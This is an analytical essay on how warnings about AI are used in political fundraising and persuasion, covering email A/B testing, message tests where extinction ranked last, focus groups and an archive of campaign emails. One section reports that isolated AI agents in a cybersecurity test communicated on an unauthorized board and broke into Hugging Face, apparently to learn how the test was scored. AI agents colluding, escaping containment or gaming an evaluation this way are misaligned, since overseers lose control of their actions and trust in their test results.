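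People who read a critical report gave an estimated 20.2 percent of their earnings, and those who read a neutral one gave 22.9 percent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Whether the protest was radical made no clear difference. The study did not test fear appeals, because the critical reports attacked the activists rather than warning about the climate. People who were more anxious about the climate gave more, but anxiety no longer predicted how much they gave once the researchers accounted for their values, guilt and other traits.

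Anxiety may still matter. Anxious people also tended to feel guilty and to think the world faced an ecological crisis, and if anxiety causes some of that guilt, holding guilt constant hides part of anxiety's effect. Bechtoldt and colleagues also asked about these feelings after people had decided what to give, so the decision may have affected the answers. Still, guilt and concern for nature were better predictors of who gave than anxiety was. People who thought the activists' protest was effective also gave more, which fits Witte's emphasis on efficacy.

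### How email tests select for alarm

Since the evidence that fear raises donations is mixed, a likely explanation for the volume of alarming email is the way campaigns test their messages. In an A/B test, a campaign sends two versions of an email to small random parts of its list, then sends the one that does better to everyone else. For *Email Campaigns That Suit the Candidate* (2024), Mummalaneni, Wang and Isaac interviewed campaign staff, who said that recipients usually get nearly identical emails apart from the name and the suggested amount. Choosing the better version is therefore worth a lot of money.

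*Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023) analyzed more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and organizations in the 2020 election cycle. It measured how often senders used six tricks to get people to open a message. Three were outright deceptions, such as making a mass email look like part of an ongoing conversation, and the typical active sender used these 5 percent of the time. The other three, which included sensational clickbait, pressured readers or exploited their curiosity without directly deceiving them. The typical sender used those 37 percent of the time.

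The researchers collected emails in different parts of the country, which let them see senders testing versions against each other. Blue State, an agency that works on such campaigns, wrote that the tricks are often there "by design", because successful programs test and keep what works. This doesn't show that fear itself improves results, since the researchers counted tricks rather than emotions. But if alarming emails usually did worse in tests, campaigns that test would presumably send fewer of them.

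A campaign that chooses the email that raises more money in a test can still raise less in the long run. In an invented example, a group asks a million email addresses for money once a week. An alarming email raises $20 per thousand recipients and causes 0.5 percent of them to unsubscribe, while an informative email raises $17 per thousand and causes 0.1 percent to unsubscribe. For simplicity, the example assumes that these rates stay the same all year and that the group adds no new addresses.

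If a share *u* of the remaining list leaves after each email, sending *n* emails to a list that starts with *N* people results in *N* × (1 − (1 − *u*)^*n*) / *u* deliveries. Over 52 weeks, the total is about 45.9 million for the alarming emails and 50.7 million for the informative ones. Mummalaneni and colleagues report that candidates routinely pay $2 to $5 per name on an email list, so the example values each name at $3.

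| | Alarming every week | Informative every week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raised by the first email | $20,000 | $17,000 |
| People who unsubscribe after the first email | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Raised in 52 weeks | $918,000 | $862,000 |
| Names left after a year | 771,000 | 949,000 |
| Value of the list after a year | $2.31 million | $2.85 million |
| Money raised plus list | $3.23 million | $3.71 million |

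The alarming program raises $56,000 more in the year but leaves the group about $480,000 worse off. The staff can't detect this loss with their weekly test. Every Monday they compare the two emails on samples from their current list, and the alarming one raises $20 to the informative one's $17. By the 42nd week, so many people have left the list that the group raises less per email than it would have if its emails had been informative from the start. The alarming email still does better in that week's test because both samples come from the same shrunken list.

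The result depends on how much the lost subscribers were worth. If they were worth less than about 31 cents each, the alarming program comes out ahead after a year. That could be true, because people who unsubscribe may be the ones who would never have given. If they were worth as much as the remaining subscribers, the informative program overtakes the alarming one in the 86th week even on cash alone, without counting the value of the list. The invented example leaves out people who stay subscribed but stop opening emails, who would add to the alarming program's losses.

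A candidate whose primary is five weeks away has good reason to take the $20. The list may have some value afterwards, but a candidate who loses for lack of money can't run again for the same seat that year. An advocacy group that expects to be working on AI in ten years has much less excuse, though its staff may face the same pressure if their boss judges them by this month's donations.

Restraint is also hard for one group to sustain alone, because its supporters still hear from less careful groups. *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* documents senders sharing people's addresses in violation of their own privacy policies, and campaigns openly buy and swap lists. The careful group therefore gives up quick donations while its supporters grow tired of appeals anyway.

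### Tired donors

Fundraisers in both parties now complain about misleading appeals. *Democrats Reckon With Digital Fundraising Tactics Ahead of 2026*, an October 2025 report in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, describes Democrats' criticism of appeals with invented deadlines and dubious promises to match donations. Pramila Jayapal, a congresswoman from Washington State, sent supporters screenshots of texts offering an "800% MATCH" and warning that democracy would be ruined if they didn't give. The Democratic National Committee sent a cease-and-desist letter to a group it accused of exploiting Democratic voters for profit.

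Jayapal and the committee both made these complaints in fundraising emails, using anger at bad fundraising to raise money. The complaints could still be sincere, and this kind of appeal may be healthier than a fake deadline, but Bores did the same thing when he turned his opponents' super PAC into a reason to give.

EMILY's List, which supports Democratic women who favor abortion rights, offered to send fewer fundraising requests to supporters who signed up to give at least $15 a month. Its digital chief, Christen Sparago, said that grassroots donors "needed a big-time break". Tannenbaum and colleagues' finding about repeated acts suggests that the offer is sensible, because a supporter who signs up once doesn't have to be frightened into giving again every week.

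By the summer of 2026 the advice had spread to the general election. In Campaigns & Elections' *Donor Fatigue Is Real*, Nisha Desai, a former fundraising director for House Democrats' campaign committee, recommended replacing "sugar-rush programs" with emails that explain a group's work and what donations pay for, such as registering voters. Telling donors what their money pays for is what Witte calls an efficacy message. Dave Purkert, whose firm has several Republican senators as clients, wanted to build relationships with donors instead of treating each gift as a transaction.

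Neither Desai nor Purkert gave figures for how many donors had stopped giving or how much better the calmer emails did. Both also sell fundraising services, and clients pay for advice on writing better emails. Purkert himself said that donors "haven't gone away". Alarm may plausibly wear donors out, and the invented example shows how this could be true even when every test result contradicts it, but the evidence is still mostly the word of people in the business.

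### The missing experiment on AI

None of these experiments asked people to donate in response to a warning about AI. Message tests can show which AI warnings change people's opinions, but the NARAL letters showed that the best message for one purpose can be a poor one for another. An archive of AI emails shows what campaigns sent but not how much money the emails raised.

A group with a large mailing list could easily test whether warnings about AI raise more money than other urgent appeals. It could divide the list at random and send one part a warning about extinction, another a warning about AI money in elections, and a third an equally urgent appeal that doesn't mention AI, asking each for the same gift for the same purpose. To learn whether donors tire of these appeals, it would have to keep the groups separate and count donations again a year later. Some campaigns have probably run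 the initial comparison privately, but they have little reason to publish results that would help their competitors. Mummalaneni and colleagues found very little academic research on how well political emails work.

Until someone publishes such a test, research on other subjects supports a modest guess that a warning about AI will raise more money when it names an opponent, asks for a single gift and says what the gift will do. Fundraisers can easily do all three when warning about super PACs, but it is harder when warning about extinction. Nothing in the research suggests that making extinction warnings more frightening would raise more money.

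That guess applies to small gifts from strangers. In the Ohio experiment, about one recipient in 300 gave, a typical rate for letters to people who have never given. MIRI's 350 donors gave $5,000 each on average, after reading long arguments that many of them already knew well. MIRI would lose more money if a few of these donors lost interest than a candidate loses from a bad email, and no experiment on mailing lists shows whether they keep giving out of fear, habit or agreement with the argument.

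## Which warnings about AI move people to act

Nobody has published a test of how AI warnings affect donations, but campaigners, pollsters and academics have measured other responses. Some asked people which message they found most compelling or how likely they thought a catastrophe was. A few counted signatures on real petitions, which are better evidence than stated intentions.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. Some read a statement on automation and AI by a fictional politician, who either promised growth and new jobs, warned of lost jobs and worse working conditions, or mentioned both. Others read nothing. Everyone could then pick one of three petitions to support and, at the end of the survey, follow a link to sign it on Change.org. Almost 43 percent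 said they intended to sign, but only about 3 percent of all respondents did.

The warning about jobs raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by almost 7 points, from 64 percent among those who read no statement. But the statements as a whole made people less willing to sign a petition, by about 3 points among those who read one of the two less gloomy versions. All three statements ended with a promise of new policies, which may have led readers to think that someone was already dealing with the problem. Of the people who signed, 52 percent chose the balanced petition and 36 percent the pessimistic one.

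### Extinction came last in two tests

Battiston and colleagues asked only about the economy, but Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of warning in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, and want the public to demand rules that would also prevent a catastrophe. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

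Each person answered 15 questions. Every question displayed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The simplest way to score such a test is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Each person saw 60 messages, including repeats, so each of the 18 appeared about 3,500 times. A message that people picked as best and worst equally often scores zero. People must pick one best and one worst message in every question. This stops them from calling everything important, but it also means that some messages always score poorly. The scores would look much the same whether all 18 messages moved people to act or none did.

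Among the themes, jobs ranked first, children second and extinction last. Extinction ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Three messages per theme is a small sample. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one line, in which someone said that AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that line, the theme scored about zero.

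The focus groups also cast doubt on whether the winning message, about jobs, would move people to act. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who finds a message about jobs very compelling might therefore respond by signing up for a course rather than by taking political action.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 it ran a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about harms from AI and then showed how willing they were to act. The group published its plan for the trial before collecting the data. On the group's index, environmental harm scored 100, lost jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest. Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

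Environmental warnings score exactly 100 on the index, so the scores are presumably relative to the best performer. Extinction's score of 14 therefore doesn't mean that 14 percent of readers would act to prevent it, or that environmental warnings recruit seven times as many people. Indexes like this often combine several measures and rescale each one to run from the weakest harm to the strongest. If this one does, a difference of a few percentage points in the share of people who signed could become 86 points on the index. The order of the harms is more informative than the gaps between their scores.

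In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where projects look for donors, Social Change Lab planned a split-sample experiment, in which random groups see different messages. The lab also promised to advise at least two large AI advocacy groups. Its founder had worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, and its recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund. The result may still be right, but people with this background probably know how to write well about environmental damage, and preregistration can't correct for differences in how well the messages are written.

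Anger was the only emotion that predicted whether people acted. The lab already thought anger was important before the trial. One of its staff had written in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that anger was the most obvious ingredient of a social movement. Earlier American research also found that anger mobilized voters more than anxiety did. But people who were going to sign a petition anyway may also get angry more easily. People were also readier to act when the harm was already happening and when they felt concern for others.

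Extinction did worst in both tests, but it is harder to tell what does best because each test left out a topic that did well in the other. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test the environment, which did best in Britain, and the British trial did not test children and AI companions, though children came second in the American test. News also affects these results. Social Change Lab saw a surge of anger about child safety in people's written answers the week Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, was in the headlines for producing fake nude images.

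Events outside the surveys fit the British ranking. A petition against a proposed data center in a small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. PauseAI's joint march in London, at about the same time, drew a few hundred people. But this comparison overstates the appeal of the environmental message, because the Pennsylvanians also had a better chance of winning. A town can refuse a building permit, while no single authority can stop the development of superintelligence.

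### Why people might not respond to extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid thinking about their own death, and according to terror management theory, reminders of it make them cling to their existing beliefs. People also underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of AI rapidly improving itself feel unrealistic. Finally, they engage more readily with things they can connect to their own lives, and no one has experienced an AI takeover.

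Psychologists have found each of these effects in other settings, but Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct evidence that any of them occurs with AI. Their message test can't provide any, because it recorded which messages people picked but not why.

Avoidance of death is the least convincing of the three explanations. The theme of weapons of mass destruction also reminds people that they could die, yet it did better than extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss another case that doesn't fit, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. They attribute its influence to people's memories of cities bombed in the Second World War. That is reasonable, but it is an explanation based on familiarity. If viewers were moved by a film about their own deaths, fear of death can't always make people turn away.

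A simpler explanation is that people don't think extinction is likely. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60 percent of people in various polls say they worry about losing control of AI, yet most of the public considers a catastrophe unlikely. If thoughts of death put people off, campaigners should talk about something else, but if people just find the danger far-fetched, better evidence might change their minds.

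### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in of July 2026 gave campaigners such evidence. OpenAI had been testing its agents on cybersecurity tasks in a closed environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored.

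The message-testing firm Engagious happened to be running focus groups at the time. It held separate sessions for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August, according to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Participants in a dial test usually turn a dial up or down as they listen, which shows which sentences they like.

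In July, the script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious then replaced the three executives with a plain account of the break-in. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people stopped seeing future dangers as implausible scaremongering. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

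The memo gives no group sizes or scores and names no client. Focus groups are too small to measure an effect, and Engagious changed more than one thing between rounds. The August script also admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. The break-in may explain most of the improvement, but the groups can't show how much. They also recorded only reactions in the room, so they don't show whether anyone wrote to Congress afterward.

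The result is still some evidence for the simpler explanation. The August script was no less frightening than the July one, so if people were shutting out thoughts of death, it should have failed too. The result also suggests that campaigns rely too much on the executives' warnings. MIRI's *Do not accept*, for example, relies on a statement that Altman and Amodei signed, and conservatives who distrust the two men may be suspicious of it because they signed. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a forum post by a specialist in climate communication, suggests training doctors, scientists and religious leaders to talk about AI, because AI safety groups have neglected the question of whom people trust.

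The agents apparently broke in to find out how a test was scored, not to hurt anyone. Agents that break rules this way are a serious problem, but a script that moves from the break-in to AI killing everyone leaves out most of the argument.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each read a story about AI risks and rated their concern before and after. Every story raised concern, and stories about identifiable victims raised it more than stories that used statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Warnings about extinction have no identifiable victim because everyone would die. The study did not measure whether people acted on their concern or whether it lasted.

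### An hour on extinction at Harvard

A short message may be an unfair test of an unfamiliar argument. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience that heard the argument at length. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

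About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. That sounds dramatic, but people chose from ranges such as 40–60 percent, so a few of them switching to the next range could move the median by 20 points. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people did not change their answer. Those who had heard least about the argument changed most:

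| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The bottom row represents two people who became less worried. The top row suggests that newcomers who hear the whole argument tend to accept it, though the 60 percent is only nine people. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who had just changed their minds may have underestimated how much they knew beforehand.

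People who spend an evening at a talk about extinction are unusual, and before Soares spoke, this audience's median estimate of the risk was already ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. There was no comparison group, and people may have felt they ought to report more worry after hearing a worried speaker, who was also one of the study's two authors. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority was already 93 percent and rose to 96 percent after the talk. Nobody measured whether the attendees later acted on their concern.

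### Warnings that win votes

Political parties test AI messages to learn which ones win them support. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a 2026 slide deck, draws on several large online surveys and on experiments with more than a thousand short videos. Its last slide ranks the video topics by how much they raised support for Democrats. Videos that combined AI with populism, which sets ordinary people against a rich elite, ranked highest.

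AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other in a year. People's worries were mostly economic. Seventy-nine percent were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI, while 56 percent were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year. Blue Rose concluded that voters see AI as one more way for the rich to get ahead in a system already rigged in their favor. British people express a similar view. *UK Compass*, which surveyed 2,774 adults in Britain, quotes a former teacher in Lancashire who said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us."

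The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, calls the survey a Democratic messaging document in *Polling as Propaganda* and says that Blue Rose asked leading questions. One question offered a choice between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, "even if" that limited tech companies' profits, and encouraging innovation, "even if" companies profited while eliminating American jobs. Respondents preferred the first option by 58 to 20 percent. ITIF is right that we can learn little from this result, because the first option promised new jobs and health care, while the second left out the lower prices and new jobs that people usually cite in favor of innovation.

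Two of ITIF's other complaints are weaker. It says that Blue Rose primed people by telling them the economy was rigged, but Blue Rose asked about rigging in a December survey and about workers in a March one. ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of burying a finding that Americans were almost evenly split, with 44 percent optimistic about the future development of AI and 41 percent pessimistic. That finding is on the same slide as the result ITIF calls alarming, that 69 percent thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. ITIF doesn't mention a third question on the slide, about AI's long-term effect on society, on which 18 percent were optimistic and 39 percent pessimistic. Small changes in wording move these numbers a great deal, which is a reason to distrust any single one, including the one ITIF prefers.

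ITIF's best criticism concerns the claim in a sample script that AI will probably eliminate 75 percent of American jobs within five years. The deck gives no source for this, and ITIF says that mainstream economists have produced no estimate close to it. "They are not measuring public opinion; they are optimizing disinformation," it writes. A message test measures how well a claim works, whether or not it is true. Trippenbach and colleagues' test has the same limitation, as does any fundraiser's A/B test.

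The script also promises a guaranteed new job to anyone AI replaces, protected income up to $250,000, free healthcare and a secure home. People who liked it may have liked the promises more than they feared the job losses. Supporting Democrats in a survey also takes little effort, so Blue Rose's result shows which warnings might help a candidate, but not which would bring people to a meeting or a march.

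### Whether to lead with jobs or with extinction

Given these results, groups that worry most about AI causing human extinction could open with the subjects people respond to and raise extinction later, or they could lead with extinction and accept a smaller audience.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend the first course, arguing that a scandal about chatbots and teenage suicide could produce laws that also guard against catastrophe, such as mandatory testing before release and independent audits. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points to the climate movement, which linked immediate problems like traffic pollution to a long-term one and united varied groups.

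Nobody has shown that this approach works for AI. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could stall at parental controls for chatbots, which might calm the public without leading to anything more general. Engagious had expected that starting with current worries about jobs, children and data centers would make people more willing to believe in catastrophe, but in July those worries were not enough without the break-in.

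Engagious also found that participants supported all six policies it tested, including mandatory incident reports, government testing of AI systems and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Groups that want these measures may not need to persuade people about extinction, and an honest argument about jobs and privacy could be enough. Present harms do much less, however, to justify a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

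Some evidence also supports leading with extinction. *One year of PauseAI UK* argues for organizing citizens to "boldly advocate for an AI pause". ControlAI, whose briefings to British lawmakers are almost entirely about extinction, had won its 125 signatures by May 2026. But no comparison group of lawmakers heard about jobs instead, and spending half an hour with an expert is very different from scrolling past an ad, as a voter might. No published test shows that warnings about extinction recruit more of the general public than warnings about present harms.

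The surveys may still underrate the extinction warning, because they count the people a message persuades and not how much each of them would do. In an invented example, a warning about jobs persuades 300 people in a thousand to sign a petition and do nothing more, while a warning about extinction persuades 50, one of whom gives up a career to work on the problem. The jobs warning would do better in every test described here, but the extinction warning may do more to change policy. MIRI and PauseAI do depend on a small number of very committed people. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that such people are unusual in being able to face a message about death and stay effective, which would explain why they misjudge how everyone else responds.

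The British and American tests in which extinction came last also predate the break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation in September. If people dismissed extinction mainly because it sounded like a film plot, the ranking may have changed since. Someone would have to rerun the tests to find out.

Whether an appeal is honest is a separate question from whether it works. A group that worries about both jobs and extinction can open with jobs, because its audience cares more about them, without deceiving anyone. The appeal becomes deceptive if the group mentions jobs only to attract support, or hides what it will do with that support. A fair test is whether people who signed a petition about children would feel cheated to learn what the group does with their names.

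Vague language can mislead even when no one lies. In spring 2026 a volunteer who canvassed for Alex Bores in New York reported that voters were surprisingly willing to agree that we could "lose control" of AI. A skeptic replied that most people would take this to mean that employers, companies and governments were using AI in ways ordinary people couldn't influence. If so, the voters had a different worry in mind than the volunteer did.

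Some people who worry about catastrophe would rather not mobilize the public at all. Leicht warns in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that the field is "summoning spirits it cannot control". One reader of *Messages, frames and messengers* doubted that a lack of public engagement is what holds AI safety back, and suggested that policymakers and professional groups might be better audiences. Its author answered that governments respond to issues voters care about. Leicht's warning looks most serious in light of the British trial, where people were most willing to act on environmental harm. If ControlAI recruited people with that message, many of its new members would want data center moratoriums, which it has declined to support.

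## What candidates say about AI when they ask for money

Candidates can learn which warnings work without surveys, because they can see how much money each fundraising email brings in. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, used a large archive of these emails to measure how much Democrats had begun using fear of AI to raise money. His lab, Free Systems, published the results around the start of July 2026.

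The archive belongs to Derek Willis, a data journalist who collects political fundraising appeals. Hall analyzed about 280,000 emails that candidates had sent since 2017. He sorted the senders by party and counted how many emails mentioned billionaires, Elon Musk or AI. He also read every AI email from 2026 and had Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, sort them by topic.

Hall thinks these emails show what politicians believe their supporters want to hear, because the wording has passed the campaigns' own tests. That makes a common theme worth taking seriously, but a rare theme is harder to interpret. Campaigns may have tried appeals about AI and found that they raised less money than appeals on other subjects, or they may hardly have tried them. Hall leans toward the second explanation, but the archive doesn't record donations, so it can't confirm either one.

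Some politicians send no fundraising emails, and Willis's collection misses some who do, especially in the early years. Part of any change over time could therefore come from a change in whose emails he collected. Hall warns that his method of picking out partisan senders was also imperfect, and he limits his claims about Congress to its "email-active" members.

Hall deliberately works fast, and *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026) describes how his lab releases new research every week and uses AI to help it meet "some minimal standards of rigor". But other people can check the counts. In a later post, Free Systems reported that John Horton and Milan Singh had published their own analyses of the data within an hour. Hall also disclosed there that he advises the fund of Chris Dixon, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, the firm that co-funded Leading the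 Future. This connection might affect how he interprets hostility to AI, but it is unlikely to affect the number of emails.

### Seventy-three emails

Hall found only 73 emails about AI in 2026. If they were 0.7 percent of the Democratic total, the archive held roughly 10,400 Democratic emails for the year up to that point. The share had been a third as large a year earlier, or about 24 emails in a batch of the same size. The steep growth Hall describes therefore amounts to about 50 more emails across the whole party in about half a year. Republicans' emails about AI followed a similar curve a little later.

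Of the 73 emails, 63 presented AI as a threat. The most common topic was AI as an instrument of money, oligarchy and corruption, with 19 emails (26 percent). Data centers and their energy costs came second, the Trump administration's use of AI third, and jobs and automation fourth, with 9 emails (12 percent).

Ten emails separate first place from fourth, so a few busy campaigns could change the order. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts mentioned AI in more than 7 percent of her emails in 2026. If she sent an email every other day until the end of June, she alone could account for six or seven of the 73.

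The topics also overlap. In the email that promoted his plan for a public fund, Sanders wrote mostly about oligarchs who want "more wealth and power for themselves", but he also wrote that AI smarter than humans might come to "function independently, with potentially catastrophic consequences". Sorting emails by main topic would put this one under money and leave the warning of catastrophe uncounted. The finding that most of the emails treat AI as a threat is much more reliable than the ranking of topics, because it doesn't depend on how the topics are divided.

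Still, jobs did surprisingly poorly, given that they ranked first in the American message test by Trippenbach and colleagues. That test surveyed the general public, while candidates' emails go to people who have already joined a politician's list and who may be angrier about billionaires than worried about their own work.

AI looks far more important by Hall's second measure. Nearly 40 percent of email-active Democrats in Congress had mentioned it at least once in 2026. But there were so few AI emails in total that most of these members must have brought it up only once or twice. The measure counts a member who mentions AI in one email out of 200 the same as Warren, so it shows how many Democrats have tried the subject but gives little indication of how many rely on it.

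Among the party's email-active members, the most left-wing mentioned AI more than twice as often as those near the party's middle and more than ten times as often as its centrists.

Hall compares AI's position with that of billionaires in 2019, when a similar share of Democrats had begun to attack them. But billionaires appeared in far more emails. During the 2019 presidential primary, in which Warren and Sanders both ran, about 14 percent of Democratic emails mentioned them, some twenty times AI's share in 2026. The share mentioning billionaires then fell to around 4 to 5 percent and stayed there throughout Joe Biden's presidency. It climbed above 20 percent only in early 2025, after tech executives sat in the front row at Trump's inauguration and Elon Musk began cutting government agencies. If AI follows the same path, it could appear in few emails for the next several years.

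### From July to the election

Hall's emails predate Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the news of the break-in at Hugging Face, so they can't show how candidates responded to either. The closest thing to an autumn update is a study of 21 Democrats who might run for president in 2028. Instead of emails, the research firm Upswing analyzed nearly 30,000 posts on X from 38 accounts associated with them and 3,868 press releases from 16 officeholders. Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* that mentions of technology nearly quadrupled in the posts and nearly tripled in the press releases between January and mid-October. In the press releases, only jobs and the economy came up more often than technology.

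However, Upswing counted all mentions of technology, not only AI. School phone bans, which aren't warnings about AI, were among the most frequent subjects, along with data centers. Upswing did the work for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for tech regulation and benefits if politicians think the subject is popular. The increase is large enough that some of it is probably real interest in AI. But posts on X don't ask for money, so the figures don't show whether AI's share of fundraising emails has grown since July.

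Many Democrats in close races had a reason to keep quiet about AI. In mid-September, strategists in three top House races were telling candidates not to bring up AI regulation because they feared tech groups would spend heavily against anyone who did, according to a Politico report quoted in *Consultants Urge Democrats to Dodge AI Debate* (Goddard, 2026). *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Alex Jacquez, a former White House adviser, who saw a "chilling effect" on campaigns and thought that often "it is going to be easier to say nothing". The strategists' fear had some basis, since AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

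This advice may explain part of the gap between the party's left and its center. A progressive in a safe seat can raise money with little risk by naming an AI super PAC as the villain, but a Democrat in a swing district who sends the same email might raise the same amount and then have the super PAC spend far more on attack ads. If so, the 0.7 percent understates how many candidates thought the message would work.

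Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wanted his party to ignore the consultants. Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* quotes him as saying of public anger at companies' pricing, "I smell blood in the water". He proposed banning the use of personal data to set individual prices and wages, and abolishing super PACs.

In the last week of the campaign, the Democratic group Tomorrow Together took Casar's side of the argument. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reports that the group put $4 million into ads against four House Republicans in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. The ads attacked them for voting in 2025 for the budget bill that would have blocked state AI laws. The group's own polls had found that voters in these districts cared more about that attempt than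 about data centers, and trusted Democrats over Republicans to hold AI executives accountable by seven to ten points. The group had an interest in such findings because it had already decided to run the ads, and it launched them too late for anyone to separate their effect from everything else in the race.

### The theory of issue entrepreneurs

*On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution* (Carmines and Stimson, 1986) examines how racial desegregation came to divide the American parties. In its model, politicians in Congress change their behavior first. Voters then notice that the parties stand for different things, which changes how they feel about the parties.

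*When dimensions collide* (De Vries and Hobolt, 2012) describes issue entrepreneurship as an attempt to change what parties compete over by mobilizing people around an issue that had mattered little before. "Political losers" have the most to gain from this. A party that keeps losing arguments about taxes and spending may do better on a new issue, especially one that divides the winners' supporters.

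Research on American politics treats divisive subjects, known as wedge issues, as ones that opposition parties raise, according to *Exploiting the cracks*. In countries with many parties, an opposition party that hopes to join the next coalition may avoid these issues so as not to annoy its future partners. *Issue Entrepreneurship and Multiparty Competition* (2015) argues that the parties most likely to take up new issues in those countries are the ones that have lost out on office, votes or policy. In the United States, which has only two main parties, the simpler prediction is that the party without the White House should take up new issues.

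Hall's archive covers three changes of president's party or term, enough for a rough test:

| Period | Party without the White House | What its fundraising emails did | Does this fit the theory? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017–2018 | Democrats | Mentioned billionaires in a mid-single-digit percentage of emails | Barely |
| 2019 | Democrats | Mentioned billionaires in about 14 percent | Partly, since the rise came in a contest among Democrats |
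| Around 2021 | Republicans | Attacked tech companies more than at any other time | Yes |
| The next several years | Republicans until 2025 | Attacked tech companies less and less | No |
| 2025 to mid-2026 | Democrats | Mentioned billionaires in 15 to 20 percent, and AI in under 1 percent | Yes for billionaires, weakly for AI |

Republicans' attacks on "Big Tech" peaked just after they lost the presidency, as the theory predicts. But they had a more specific grievance, since Twitter and Facebook had suspended Trump's accounts in January 2021, and most of the emails complained about censorship on social media. The attacks then faded while Republicans were still out of power. A party in opposition may be more willing to attack an industry, but it seems to need an event to provoke it, and it can lose interest without winning anything. Hall points out that the Republican campaign never produced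 a clear policy agenda and that Democrats' hostility to AI could end the same way.

AI fits De Vries and Hobolt's theory only loosely. Democrats, who were out of power, wrote about it more than Republicans did, but Republicans also wrote about it increasingly often while they governed. Most of the Democratic emails presented AI as the latest thing billionaires were doing, and billionaires were already the subject of about one email in seven. The theory describes a party that changes what an election is about, whereas these candidates used AI as new material for a campaign they were already running. Voters had not yet made AI a priority on their own, as its low rank in Blue Rose Research's survey showed.

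Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) describes Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, as one of his party's loudest skeptics of AI, even though the party controlled the White House and both houses of Congress. He opposed Ted Cruz's attempts to block state AI laws. His bills would make companies disclose layoffs caused by AI and restrict minors' access to chatbots. He urged other Republicans to see the political advantage in standing with working people who "already feel their bills are too high".

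A simpler explanation is that AI attracts politicians who want to run for president and need a way to stand out. Axios calls Hawley a potential candidate for 2028, and the Democrats in Upswing's study are all potential candidates too. The theory could still fit Hawley if he counts as a loser within his own party, whose president favors the AI industry. It could also fit Ron DeSantis, the Florida governor, who lost to Trump in the 2024 primaries and wants to regulate AI. But nearly every politician has lost something, so a theory stretched this far would no longer rule much out.

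Candidates with political ambitions can still be sincere about AI. Hawley says his views hardened after he met parents whose children had died or hurt themselves after talking to chatbots. He also says the issue could help his party.

### The public's mood before the campaign

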